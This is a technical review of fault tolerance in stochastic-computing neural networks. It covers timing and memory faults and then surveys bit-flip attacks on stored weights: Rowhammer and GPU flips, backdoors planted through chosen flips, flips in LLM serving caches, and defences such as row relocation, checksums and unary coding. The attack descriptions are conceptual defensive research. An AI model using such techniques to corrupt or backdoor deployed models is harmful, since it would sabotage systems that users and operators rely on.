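The effect of a stuck bit depends on whether the hardware handles a stream's bits one after another or side by side. *Maximizing Memory-Level Parallelism via Integrated Stochastic Logic-in-Memory Architectures* (2026) describes streams generated inside memory arrays and argues that transient errors and soft faults disturb only a fraction of a stream's bits. This is reasonable when every bit has its own cell, but in a serial design all of a stream's bits pass through the same wire. If that wire is stuck at 1, every bit reads as 1 and the stream's value is lost, however long the stream is.

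Stuck cells also tend to cause more bias than random flips if most of them are stuck at the same value. If 5% of the cells holding bipolar streams are stuck, half at 0 and half at 1, values shrink towards zero by 5%, as they would with a random flip rate of 2.5%. If all of that 5% are stuck at 1, a weight of zero becomes 0.05 on average. Every other weight below 1 also increases, so the shifts add up in a neuron that sums many positive inputs.

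### Signals that arrive late

A lower supply voltage causes timing errors because it slows every gate. These errors cluster on long paths, which fail first, and they can favour one direction of flip because a gate may take longer to switch in one direction than in the other.

Alaghi and colleagues explain why a stream might tolerate late bit changes. A late change from 0 to 1 removes a one from the stream, and a late change from 1 to 0 adds a one. Any stream has almost equal numbers of the two changes, so the errors cancel if both kinds are equally likely to be late. For example, a random 1,024-bit stream of value 0.5 changes about 256 times in each direction. If 10% of the changes in each direction arrive one cycle late, the stream loses about 26 ones and gains about 26. If the delays affect only the changes from 0 to 1, the value falls by about 0.025.

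Delays can also disrupt the overlap between streams. Alaghi and colleagues note that two signals can both arrive late without harm if they still arrive in the same cycle, but that the result may be wrong if they arrive in different cycles. In the second case, each stream keeps its value but the SCC changes. In an example by Neugebauer, a circuit is meant to square a 15-bit stream by multiplying it by a copy deliberately delayed by one cycle. The stream has eight ones and alternates almost perfectly between 1 and 0, so the ones in the two copies coincide only once, and the output is 1/15 instead of roughly 4/15.

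To keep such errors small, Alaghi and colleagues designed their circuits so that signals arrive together and errors in the two directions balance. They tested a circuit that adjusts image brightness. The stochastic version produced as good an image at 0.6 volts as at 1 volt, using a third of the energy. The binary version's signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 18.9 to 11.5 decibels at 0.9 volts and to 2.6 at 0.8 volts.

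### A network layer with slower gates

Neugebauer ran a similar test on the neural network's convolutional layer in which he had flipped random bits. He obtained the normal delay of every gate and wire from the finished circuit designs. A simulator developed by Stefan Holst at the Kyushu Institute of Technology then gave each delay a small random variation, as manufacturing would, and multiplied all delays by a common factor to imitate a lower voltage. The longest signal path took 21.8 nanoseconds in the binary layer and 26 in the stochastic one.

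The binary network failed first. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 110% of the normal delay and recovered from about 120% onwards. A glitch in the multiplier caused the drop by producing wrong bits that were mostly ones at those delays. At other delays, the wrong bits were split about equally between ones and zeros, and accuracy declined more gradually. This early failure seems to be specific to one multiplier, so another binary design might not have it.

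Both stochastic versions kept their full accuracy up to a delay of 120%. At 125%, the version with the AMax pooling circuit classified fewer than half of the images correctly, compared with about 91% without faults. The binary network did not become that inaccurate until the delay reached 150%. AMax made the network much more tolerant of random bit flips than NMax did, but with slower gates the two versions performed almost identically up to a delay of about 160%.

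The individual components show why:

| Component | Behaviour as delays grow |
|---|---|
| Multiplication, addition and activation | Little affected up to 120%, then a rapidly growing bias, at its worst near 170% |
| AMax pooling | Small errors and almost no bias at every simulated delay |
| NMax pooling | Nearly exact up to 150%, complete failure at 205% |
| Number generator | Almost unaffected up to 160%, then values gather around −1, 0 and 1 |

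The weakest component is the same in both versions and comes before the pooling circuit, so resets in AMax cannot repair the damage. AMax does well here mainly because its short signal paths leave enough spare time in the clock cycle for signals to arrive, rather than because of its number format.

For most delays, the stochastic layers had a smaller mean squared error than the binary layer but a lower classification accuracy. Neugebauer attributes this to bias. Late signals shifted most outputs of the activation circuit upwards, which suggests that more zeros turned into ones than ones into zeros. Errors in the binary layer were larger but, apart from the glitch, were spread more evenly in both directions.

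The next layer adds up many outputs, so a shift shared by all of them can do more harm than larger independent errors. Suppose a neuron adds 100 equally weighted activations. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum is typically off by 3. If each is instead too high by 0.1, the sum is off by 10, even though the mean squared error of the activations is only a ninth as large. In a real network, positive and negative weights would cancel part of the shift.

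Neugebauer compared the layers' output images at delays where both networks were 46% to 48% accurate. In the binary output, individual pixels fluctuated widely, but the outline of the object was still clear. In the stochastic output, the object blurred into the background because the errors had reduced the contrast.

At still longer delays, the AMax version regained some accuracy because errors in the number generators partly cancelled the bias from the activation circuit. A designer could hardly rely on this coincidence. Once timing errors occurred, stochastic computing also did not give the unbiased estimates that *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* describes.

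An earlier study was more favourable. Ardakani, Leduc-Primeau and colleagues (2015), in *VLSI Implementation of Deep Neural Network Using Integral Stochastic Computing*, lowered the voltage of a network for handwritten digits whose streams can carry small whole numbers instead of single bits. They measured how often each layer's neuron circuit gave a wrong output:

| Voltages of the three layers | Wrong outputs, layers 1 and 2 | Stream length | Misclassified digits | Energy saved |
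|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | None | 16 | 2.27% | n/a |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.011%, almost none | 22 | 2.30% | 14% |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.8 | 8.57%, 3.95% | 30 | 2.28% | 4% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.011%, 15.41% | 30 | 2.29% | 5% |

The first two layers tolerated many wrong outputs if the streams were longer. The last layer did not, and running it at 0.75 volts or less greatly increased misclassification. Its neurons output six-bit numbers, whereas those in the other layers output single bits.

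The largest energy saving came from the setting with almost no errors. Lowering the voltage further required longer streams, which used up most of the gain. Ardakani and colleagues also report that a fixed-point network misclassified 87% of the digits when 1% of its bits were wrong, but those errors were injected rather than caused by running a binary circuit at low voltage. They give the frequency of wrong outputs in the stochastic circuits but not their direction, so it is unclear whether the errors happened to balance as they did in the image circuits.

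### Clustered and persistent faults in memory

The stored weights were correct in all of these timing tests, but low voltage also causes memory errors. *BERRY* (2023), a study of reinforcement learning in autonomous systems, describes memory-chip measurements in which the number of faulty cells rose exponentially as the voltage fell. At a given voltage, the same cells failed no matter how often the hardware read or rewrote them.

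*BERRY* concludes that redundancy in space or time cannot mitigate such errors. This is clearly right for repeated reads of the same cell, but it seems too strong for redundancy in space, because the locations of faulty cells are unrelated from one array to another. If a stream's bits were spread across many arrays, only some of them would be faulty, and averaging would limit the damage as it does for random flips. However, the wrong bits would stay the same for every image, so an unlucky pattern of faults could permanently lower a particular chip's accuracy.

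*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) tested neural networks using error maps from real low-voltage chips. The maps record 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips separately, and most of the errors are persistent. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) simulates radiation strikes that each flip one or more neighbouring bits in the stored 8-bit weights. About a third of the strikes flip more than one bit, and the average is 2.65.

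A thousand scattered flips would damage nearly a thousand weights in such a network, while the same number in bursts of this kind would damage only about 450, many of them more severely. However, unless the memory's layout places neighbouring cells in different words, bursts can put several errors in one word, which a code that corrects a single error per word cannot repair. The advantage of protected binary words over bit-streams would therefore be smaller than under independent flips.

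These studies all use conventionally stored numbers. No published test of a network with spatially clustered or low-voltage memory faults appears to use bit-streams. Wang and colleagues included stuck faults in their work on triplet networks, but only during training, and they exposed their stochastic version only to random flips. Bacellar and colleagues use formulas that assume independent flips. They warn that the numbers would not be exact for strongly correlated failures, and call tests with such faults an important extension.

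If a network stores its weights as streams, the effect of a row failure would depend on the memory layout. The error maps come from chips whose memory arrays have 64 cells per row. If a row's control line fails, it can corrupt half of a 128-bit stream, or only one bit in each of 64 streams if the designer has spread the streams across rows. Most stochastic networks store binary words, however, so the same failure would corrupt eight 8-bit weights, as it would in a conventional network.

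## Targeted bit flips against conventionally stored weights

A failed memory row damages whichever weights it holds, but an attacker can look for the weights that matter most. A dozen bit flips targeted this way can do more harm than a hundred random ones. Most published attacks target weights stored as ordinary integers or floating-point numbers, usually in the main memory of a computer shared by several users.

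### What the attacker knows and can reach

Studies of targeted flips differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In the strongest version, the attacker has a copy of the network with all its weights and can test flips in advance. In a weaker version, the attacker knows only the types, sizes and order of the network's layers. Some studies let the attacker flip any bit in memory, while others allow only the bits that can physically flip on a particular chip. The attacker may want to make the network useless for everyone, or to have it work normally except on pictures that contain a secret pattern.

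The damage from bit flips depends on which bits flip, which a bit error rate doesn't measure. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) demonstrated this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million eight-bit weights. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered its accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, although the error rate was almost eight times as high.

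Random-flip tests estimate the average damage over all possible locations, but an attacker looks for the worst ones. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million. More than one of these combinations is probably fatal, because the number of flips needed varied from 7 to 17 when the search was repeated on a smaller network, using different sample images each time. Even so, random tests are very unlikely to hit a fatal combination.

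The attacker in this experiment knew every weight and had a few hundred sample images, but not the training data. Rakin and colleagues made all the changes in software, so their result shows how much damage 13 flips can do, but not how hard it would be to flip those bits in a real memory chip.

### Why so few flips are enough

Targeted flips do more damage than random ones partly because the bits of a stored weight differ in value. In an 8-bit integer, an attacker who always flips the leading bit changes each weight by 128 steps, while a random flip changes it by about 32 on average. The attacker can also choose flips that all push in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel.

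These two advantages do not explain the whole difference. Suppose all the flips affected a single sum in which every weight mattered equally. Thirteen flips of leading bits in the same direction would shift the sum by 1,664 steps. A hundred random flips would typically shift it by about 520 steps in either direction. A threefold difference seems too small to explain why the targeted flips caused complete failure while the random flips caused a loss of 0.6 points, so much of the damage must come from the choice of weights.

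A later experiment supports this. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) simulated an older attack, B3FA, which flips leading bits without using sample images to measure their effect. With up to 32 flips, it reduced only one of six networks to chance accuracy, and did so in at most 2% of runs.

A weight's importance depends partly on its position in the network. Rakin and colleagues attacked the first and last layers of VGG-16, another image classifier, separately. Twenty flips in the first layer lowered accuracy to 10.06%, about the level of guessing among ten classes, while twenty flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. An error in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. Convolutional layers also reuse each weight across the whole picture, so one wrong weight can affect all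 of it. Early layers are not always the weakest, however, and in ResNets, where some connections skip layers, the most damaging flips were spread fairly evenly across layers.

Neither size nor lower precision gave much protection. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18 but needed only 11 flips. On smaller networks, Rakin and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of flips and the precision of the weights, which was four, six or eight bits. The leading bit covers about half of a weight's range in all three formats. (One-bit weights are a different case, since they have no minor bits.)

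Training with faults helps against random flips, but when Rakin and colleagues trained a network with one damaging flip per batch of images, it became no more resistant to the targeted attack. They attribute this to the network's huge number of bits, some of which will remain vulnerable even if it learns to cope with flips in several others.

### Rowhammer and its limits

Most bit-flip attacks on neural networks rely on Rowhammer, a disturbance effect in DRAM, the usual main memory of computers. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory restores it, typically every 64 milliseconds. If a program opens and closes one row of cells tens of thousands of times within that interval, some cells in nearby rows can gain or lose enough charge to flip. The program doesn't have to access the affected row, so memory access permissions don't prevent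 the flip.

The direction of a flip depends on the physical layout of the memory. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports tests on ordinary DDR4 modules and explains the results with simulations of individual cells. Each row has a control line that opens its cells, and hammering the row on either side, by switching its line on and off repeatedly, can disturb a cell. One of these two lines opens a cell that shares a small island of silicon with the disturbed cell. Switching this line drives electrons into the disturbed cell, which turns a 1 into a 0. The other line only passes by the island, and switching it draws electrons out, which turns a 0 into a 1. Because the cells are staggered, hammering one row affects alternate cells of a neighbouring row in opposite directions. The tests found this pattern in every module, repeating every 64 or 512 bits.

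Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, examined three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different manufacturers, dividing the memory into four-kilobyte pages, the unit in which an operating system allocates it. The share of pages with at least one vulnerable cell was 7.1% in one module, 36.7% in another and 60.9% in the third. Even chips of the same model differ widely. But sustained hammering flips the same cells in a given module each time, so an attacker who can examine the module beforehand knows which cells will flip.

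Flipping one exact bit is difficult because few memory cells are vulnerable. In a server tested by Abumandour and colleagues, about 37 of every million bits could flip, half from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. A 32,768-bit page therefore had about one vulnerable cell on average. For a given bit of a weight, only about one page in 53,000 would have a vulnerable cell in the right position that flips in the right direction, or about five pages per gigabyte.

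Less vulnerable memory makes a precise attack far harder. For a gigabyte of memory in which only one bit in 100 million can flip, Abumandour and colleagues calculated a chance of about 0.3% of finding a suitable place for one exact bit. For 28 exact bits, the average that one small network required, the chance was about 2 in 10¹¹³. The number of flips in a software simulation is therefore a poor measure of the difficulty of a physical attack, which also depends on how precisely the attacker has to place them.

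### Flips in real memory chips

Roy and colleagues used real bit flips to plant a backdoor, which makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain pattern. They worked on a desktop computer and assumed the attacker knew all the weights. The network gave the attacker's label to about 90% of pictures with the pattern, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%.

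Roy and colleagues also tested OneFlip, an earlier attack that plants a backdoor in a floating-point network with a single flip. On the three real modules, hammering also flipped other cells in the same pages. This lowered VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, so its owner would probably notice that something was wrong. Roy and colleagues avoided this in their own attack by planning for every flip that a module would produce. On an integer version of ResNet-20, their attack caused 70 to 86 flips, compared with 12 for an earlier backdoor that existed only in software.

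The 90% success rate overstates the effect of the flips, because the pattern already misled the integer version of ResNet-20 in 62% of cases and the floating-point version in 49% without any flipped bits. On the module used for this comparison, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

The attack by Abumandour and colleagues required knowledge of only the network's structure, not its weights or any sample images. Integer networks usually store a few values at higher precision than the weights, including the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their sums. A bias often has 32 bits, and a flip in one of the upper bits can make it far larger than any normal sum. In ResNet-18, one random flip among these higher-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one random flip among the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero.

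Random tests can easily miss this weakness. In the six image and speech networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the 8-bit weights held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits. If only 0.2% of the bits belong to high-precision values, 64 random flips miss all of them 88% of the time. Random flips rarely hit a layer's scale and offset for the same reason, but an attacker can target them directly. In a small speech network with 9.7% of its bits in high-precision values, flips spread over the whole network reduced accuracy to the level of guessing in a third of runs.

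Because any flip among the high-precision values is likely to do harm, the attacker does not need to flip a specific bit. In simulations of the least vulnerable memory, the attack succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three attacks that choose individual bits never succeeded. The researchers then caused real flips on an Intel server with DDR4 memory. The median accuracy of all ten networks, including four language models, fell to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. ResNet-50, the most resistant, dropped from 96.1% to 13.4%.

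An attacker can also flip bits in the program that processes the weights instead of in the weights themselves. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied networks that a compiler had turned into stand-alone programs. The attacker again knew only the network's structure. In tests on actual DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, for both integer and floating-point networks.

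Even random flips are dangerous in such code. For *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers flipped every bit in the code of 13 compiled networks, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the bits were individually fatal, and at that rate 24 random flips would ruin a network about half the time. The three integer networks had smaller shares, from 0.5% to 2.2%, but each still had more than 11,000 fatal bits. A more tolerant number format for the weights would not protect against these flips in the code.

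In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs many large networks. *GPUHammer* reports up to eight flips in four sections of the memory on an NVIDIA A6000 card. According to SecurityWeek, a single flip lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. NVIDIA confirmed the findings and pointed customers to the card's error correction. Such a large drop from one flip suggests that the weight was stored in floating point, since Rakin and colleagues had found that flipping one leading exponent bit could ruin ResNet-18.

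Error correction on GPUs does not fully protect against bit flips. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, note that it is often off by default on cards with this type of memory, and that three or more flips in one protected word can defeat it. Their study concerns temporary data. When many requests to a language model begin with the same text, the server processes that text once and reuses the intermediate results, so a wrong bit in them can affect every later request that uses them.

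Yamamoto and Matsuura injected the flips in software on an NVIDIA workstation. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in each number, the answers almost always remained readable, though many changed. In a list of elements, for example, "helium" became "oxygen". Users could overlook such errors much more easily than a classifier whose accuracy has fallen to chance. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can physically reach a chosen block of this data with Rowhammer.

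| Study | What the flips changed | Source of the flips | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | Integer weights | Software | No particular device |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Program code | Real DDR4 memory | Computer running compiled networks |
| Lin and colleagues | An image classifier | Real GPU memory | NVIDIA A6000 card |
| Roy and colleagues | Integer and floating-point weights | Real DDR4 memory | Desktop computer |
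| Abumandour and colleagues | Biases and other high-precision values | Simulation, then real DDR4 memory | Intel server |
| Yamamoto and Matsuura | Temporary data of a language model | Software | NVIDIA workstation |

None of these experiments used an edge accelerator, the kind of small device for which engineers usually design stochastic networks. Rowhammer affects DRAM, so an accelerator that keeps its weights in on-chip memory is not exposed to it in the same way. Abumandour and colleagues exclude such devices from their attack, but cite earlier work in which a laser, or another user of a shared programmable chip, caused faults in on-chip memory. They also mention that Gongye and Fei injected single bit flips into integer networks on a programmable accelerator and found that the layers' scaling factors were single points of failure. Laser attacks require special equipment and physical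 access to the chip, so they mainly threaten devices that an attacker can take away and open.

### Turning chosen flips into random ones

Some defences try to stop the attacker from choosing which bits to flip. In *DNN-Defender*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) aim to reduce targeted Rowhammer attacks to "a random attack level". If they succeed, the network only has to tolerate scattered flips, and many networks tolerate these well at low rates.

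The defender first searches for the most damaging bits, much as an attacker would, and puts the rows containing them on a priority list. While the network runs, the memory repeatedly copies these rows to random new locations. Each copy restores the full charge in the cells, so an attacker has to start hammering again. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can follow a row to its new location, so the defence does not depend on keeping the locations secret.

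In their simulations, 20 targeted flips lowered the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-20 from 91.71% to 10.90%. With the defence, accuracy was still 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips. None of the targeted bits changed, because the priority list covered them, so this result does not show that the network can tolerate 1,150 wrong bits.

In a harder test, the attacker could move on to bits outside the list. When 8,000 bits in VGG-11 were protected instead of 2,000, the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage. With 24,000 protected bits, further targeted flips did little more harm than random ones, because the most damaging bits were already protected.

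The memory has to copy every protected row before hammering can flip its cells, which limits the length of the list. According to Zhou and colleagues, the defence can protect about 55,000 targeted bits if a flip takes 8,000 row openings, but only about 7,000 bits if it takes 1,000 openings. Newer memory tends to flip after fewer openings, so the limit is becoming tighter. As far as the published method describes, the list contains only weight bits, so it would leave out the biases that Abumandour and colleagues attacked. Zhou and colleagues tested the design with circuit and system simulations, not on a manufactured memory chip.

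Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) have the same aim in *ObfusBFA* but use software. They insert random dummy operations that shift the network's data and code in memory, so that a list of vulnerable bits prepared in advance no longer matches their locations. The method relies on random flips being nearly harmless. To support that assumption for code, they reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematical library, one at a time. Only 85 of these changes reduced accuracy, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout.

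That result may not apply to other code. In the compiled networks described in *BITSHIELD*, the share of fatal bits was about 50 times the share of jumps that reduced accuracy in the library. The two tests also differ because a random flip can alter any instruction, not only the direction of a jump. For stored values, Abumandour and colleagues argue, but did not test, that their attack would get around *ObfusBFA* because it works with almost any flip among the biases and does not need exact positions. They did test their attack against Aegis, a defence that takes each answer from a randomly chosen exit in the network. Aegis raised the median number of flips needed for ResNet-18 only from four to six.

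Reducing an attack to random flips therefore helps only if the flips fall randomly across the whole network. If an attacker can confine them to a small group of sensitive values, the attack can succeed without targeting exact positions within that group.

### Detection and stronger codes

*BITSHIELD* checks for tampering while a compiled network is running. It monitors the network's internal decision process for abnormalities, which can reveal changes in both weights and code. An attacker might try to disable the check by flipping bits in its code, so the system uses a checksum of the code as a key for the calculation. Altered code produces a wrong key and raises an alarm.

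Chen, Yuan and colleagues report that this defence stopped 97.51% of attacks, even when the attacker knew how it worked, and slowed the networks by 2.47% on average. About one attack in 40 still succeeded. If attempts were independent and unlimited, an attacker would have a better than 50% chance of at least one success after 28 attempts, although the earlier alarms would give the owner time to react. The method covers only compiled networks. Yan and colleagues add that it does not work for integer networks, because it depends on gradients that cannot be calculated for them. That would rule it out for many small devices.

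Simpler checks compare stored weights with a short signature made before deployment. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) summarises two. RADAR keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights and detects 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18, using 5.6 kilobytes of extra memory. HASHTAG detects all of them with 1.8 kilobytes. Both detection rates apply to attacks that search for individual weight bits. RADAR fails if the attacker also flips the checksum, and HASHTAG checks only the layers such a search is likely to choose. Biases take up very little memory, so adding them to a check should add almost no overhead, but Abumandour and colleagues found that most defences leave them out.

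Velčický and colleagues store each weight in a longer code, chosen so that the changes an attacker is most likely to want require many flips. The method does not try to detect flips. In ordinary 4-bit notation, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so a single flip turns 5 into −3. In their example code, the same change takes seven flips. On several image classifiers, the code multiplied the number of flips an attack needed by 6.6 to 7.6 for 4-bit weights and by 11.3 to 12.4 for 8-bit weights. It did not change accuracy without faults or require retraining, but the weights took up 50% to 125% more memory.

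If the number of flips needed to attack ResNet-18 rose twelvefold, from 13 to about 160, it would still be small, at fewer than two for every million weight bits. The code helps more against Rowhammer than against an attacker who can flip any bit at will, as in the software tests, because the extra flips have to fall in the same few bits of memory and Rowhammer can flip only vulnerable cells. If 37 in a million cells are vulnerable and their positions are independent, the chance that seven particular cells are all vulnerable is about 1 in 10³¹.

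The code also needs a decoder to turn the stored bits back into ordinary weights. Velčický and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the decoder, because small devices usually keep their programs in flash memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. On a server, the decoder would normally run from DRAM, exposed to the same kind of attack as the compiled networks.

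## Whether equally weighted bits withstand chosen flips

Velčický and colleagues lengthen the code for each weight so that a damaging change takes several flips instead of one. A bit-stream takes this idea much further because all its bits count equally, so an attacker has to flip a large part of the stream to change a weight a lot. This protects a network only if the memory under attack holds streams, but most stochastic networks store binary words in that memory.

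### The most that chosen flips can do

Flipping one bit of an N-bit unipolar stream changes its value by exactly 1/N, whichever bit it is, so k flips change it by at most k/N. On the bipolar scale, which is twice as wide, the limit is 2k/N.

On average, a random flip changes the value of an 8-bit word about 32 times as much as that of a 256-bit stream. Flipping the word's leading bit, which an attacker can target, changes it 128 times as much. For a fixed number of flips, equal weighting therefore helps more against an attacker than against random faults.

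The attacker can still choose the direction of the flips, so that they do not cancel. Take a 1,024-bit stream with 512 ones. Sixty-four random flips hit about as many ones as zeros and typically change the value by about 0.008. If an attacker flips only zeros, all 64 changes add up and the value rises by 0.0625. The gap widens as the number of flips grows:

| Flips in a half-full 1,024-bit stream | All in one direction | Typical change if random |
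|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 64 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

Choosing whether to flip ones or zeros matters less for streams near the ends of the range. A stream of value 0.9 has so few zeros that 64 random flips lower it by 0.05 on average. The choice still matters for most weights in a trained network, because they are close to zero, which bipolar encoding represents as a stream of half ones.

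The same limit applies to a whole network. Rakin and colleagues ruined ResNet-18 with 13 flips, which could move its 8-bit weights by at most 13 × 128, or 1,664, steps in total. If every weight were stored as a 256-bit stream, the same movement would take 1,664 flips, but the network would have 3 billion weight bits instead of 93 million. The attacker would need to flip about one bit in 2 million, compared with one in 7 million for the binary words.

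Equal weighting makes the bits within one weight interchangeable, but an attacker can still pick the weights that matter most.

Taking a majority vote over several stored copies of a one-bit weight protects better against random flips than averaging the copies, but averaging protects better against chosen flips. For example, if an attacker must reverse 20 one-bit weights to change a neuron's output and the memory holds 15 copies of each, voting forces the attacker to flip 8 copies per weight, or 160 in total. With averaging, each flip changes a weight by only a fifteenth of a full reversal, so the attack takes 300 flips. The network of repeated one-bit weights by Aygun, Gunes and De Vleeschouwer uses averaging, but they tested it only with random flips.

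Real attackers may be able to make far fewer flips. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the most common tools can typically cause only one flip. For integer networks, one critical flip can be enough for an attack to succeed. In a network with stored 256-bit streams, one flip would change one weight by about as much as rounding it to the next 8-bit value.

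### What published designs keep in memory

If an attacker flips the leading bit of a stored 7-bit weight, 0.30 becomes −0.70, just as it would if a random fault flipped that bit. The number generator then encodes the wrong weight, and a longer stream would only encode it more precisely. If the weight were stored as a 128-bit stream instead, the attacker would have to flip 64 bits to make the same change.

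Most published designs convert weights on the fly in this way. The recent network by Wang, Reviriego and colleagues, for example, generates its input and weight streams on demand.

Sim and Lee explain why designers prefer binary storage. Some stochastic chips give every neuron its own circuit, so intermediate results can pass straight from layer to layer, but these chips can hold only small networks. A chip for larger networks computes each layer piece by piece and saves the intermediate results. Sim and Lee recommend saving them as conventional binary numbers, because streams would need too much storage and memory bandwidth. In these designs, the activations are therefore also binary words while in memory.

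Storing streams instead is possible, but the protection depends on how much memory the designer is willing to use:

| Stored form of a weight | Bits | Largest change from one flip, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit binary word | 8 | 50% |
| 256-bit stream | 256 | 0.4% |
| 128-bit stream | 128 | 0.8% |
| 16 copies of a one-bit weight | 16 | 6% |
| Ternary weight, two-bit stream | 2 | 50% |
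| Ternary weight, binary | 2 | 100% |
| One-bit weight | 1 | 100% |

For ResNet-18, replacing 8-bit words with 256-bit streams would increase the weight memory from about 12 to 374 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues' two-bit streams need no extra memory, but they require larger arithmetic circuits. In the largest layer they compared, the stream circuit took up twice the area of the binary one but used about a third of the energy.

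A designer could instead use the 256 bits per weight for an error-correcting code. A Reed–Muller code of that length recovers an 8-bit word exactly after any 63 flips, whereas 63 flips in one direction would change a stream's value by about a quarter of its range. However, the code needs a decoder and can fail abruptly beyond 63 flips, while the error in a stream grows gradually.

No published experiment appears to have attacked the stored weights of a stochastic network with chosen bit flips, so any conclusion about such an attack must be inferred from how these networks store their weights and from attacks on other hardware. A stochastic network that stores its weights as 8-bit words should be about as vulnerable as an integer network with the same weights. Both avoid the huge errors that a flip can cause in floating-point weights. If the memory instead holds long bit-streams, an attack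 should need many more flips. These inferences do not cover the number generators and counters, where a single error can last more than one clock cycle.

### Unary weights in a photonic accelerator

The closest experiment is in *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which studied a photonic accelerator, a device that multiplies matrices with light. Some of these accelerators set the brightness for an 8-bit weight using a modulator with 255 equal segments, each switched by one bit. Such hardware already needs the weight in a unary code, so storing it in that form requires no extra conversion. The code puts all its ones first, as a thermometer code does, so the experiment tests equal weighting but not random bit order.

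The attacker in this study knows the network and its weights, has a small batch of images, and can measure how strongly each weight affects the result. The attack, by Rakin and colleagues, flips at most 100 bits. On VGG-8, a small image classifier with 8-bit weights, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 13.5% in the worst case.

With the full defence, accuracy never fell below 86.1%, and it needed only 2.4% more memory. On ResNet-18 and the harder CIFAR-100 images, the defence raised the lowest accuracy under attack from 2.2% to 57.2%, compared with 60.2% before the attack. But this defence combines unary encoding with a second method, weight locking. Checksums detect groups of weights that an attacker may have changed, and the hardware replaces those weights with values chosen in advance. Locking by itself raised average accuracy under attack from 32% to 83%.

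Lu and colleagues also tested unary encoding without locking, again on VGG-8:

| Weights in unary code | Extra memory | Worst accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.5% | 32.9% |
| 0.1%, spread evenly over the layers | 3.3% | 19.7% | 39.2% |
| 0.1%, in the most sensitive layers | 3.3% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| 0.5%, in the most sensitive layers | 17.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| 2%, in the most sensitive layers | 67.9% | 87.1% | 87.3% |

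Equal weighting can stop this attack, but whether it does depends on which weights the defender protects. The two rows for 0.1% use the same code and the same amount of memory, yet their worst results differ by 56 points. A gap this large is expected if a few weights matter far more than the rest.

Lu and colleagues choose which weights to protect partly by simulating the attack on different selections and keeping the one that holds up best. This tunes the defence to one method of attack. They do not say whether the attacker knows the encoding, and they assume the attacker cannot change the scaling factors or lookup tables. An attacker who searched for damaging bits by another method might find more of them among the weights that remain ordinary binary words, which make up at least 98% of the total.

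Encoding every weight would remove this weakness. Then 100 flips could move the weights by a total of 100/255 of one weight's range, less than a single leading-bit flip in a binary word. However, the weight memory would be 32 times as large, and Lu and colleagues did not test such a network.

The scheme can shorten the code by dropping bits that serve only to make all codes equally long. In the full code for a 3-bit number, 2 is 1100000, and dropping the last three zeros leaves 1100. For negative weights, the scheme drops leading ones instead. Most of the sensitive weights are close to zero and have short codes, so protecting 2% of the weights takes 6.0% extra memory instead of 67.9%. Shortening the code should also tighten the limit on damage, because an attacker cannot flip bits that aren't stored.

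### One-bit weights

Before this work, the best-known defence based on number format was to reduce every weight to a single bit. A one-bit weight is in effect a stream of length one, so a flip moves it across its entire range. If networks resisted flips only because each flip can change a weight only slightly, one-bit networks would be extremely fragile.

In fact, they withstand many more flips than integer networks do. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RA-BNN*, reduced both weights and activations to one bit. This made the network less accurate, so they also widened its layers during training to recover the loss. They then counted the flips that the Bit-Flip Attack needed to bring ResNet-20 down to 10% on CIFAR-10, the level of guessing:

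| Version of ResNet-20 | Weight bits | Accuracy before attack | Flips needed | Share of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 2.16 million | 91.7% | 20 | 0.0009% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.08 million | 90.3% | 25 | 0.002% |
| One-bit | 0.27 million | 82.3% | 1,080 | 0.4% |
| One-bit, widened (RA-BNN) | 1.94 million | 90.2% | 2,519 | 0.13% |

Widening the network more than doubled the number of flips needed to ruin it but made the network seven times as large, so flipping a smaller share of its bits was enough.

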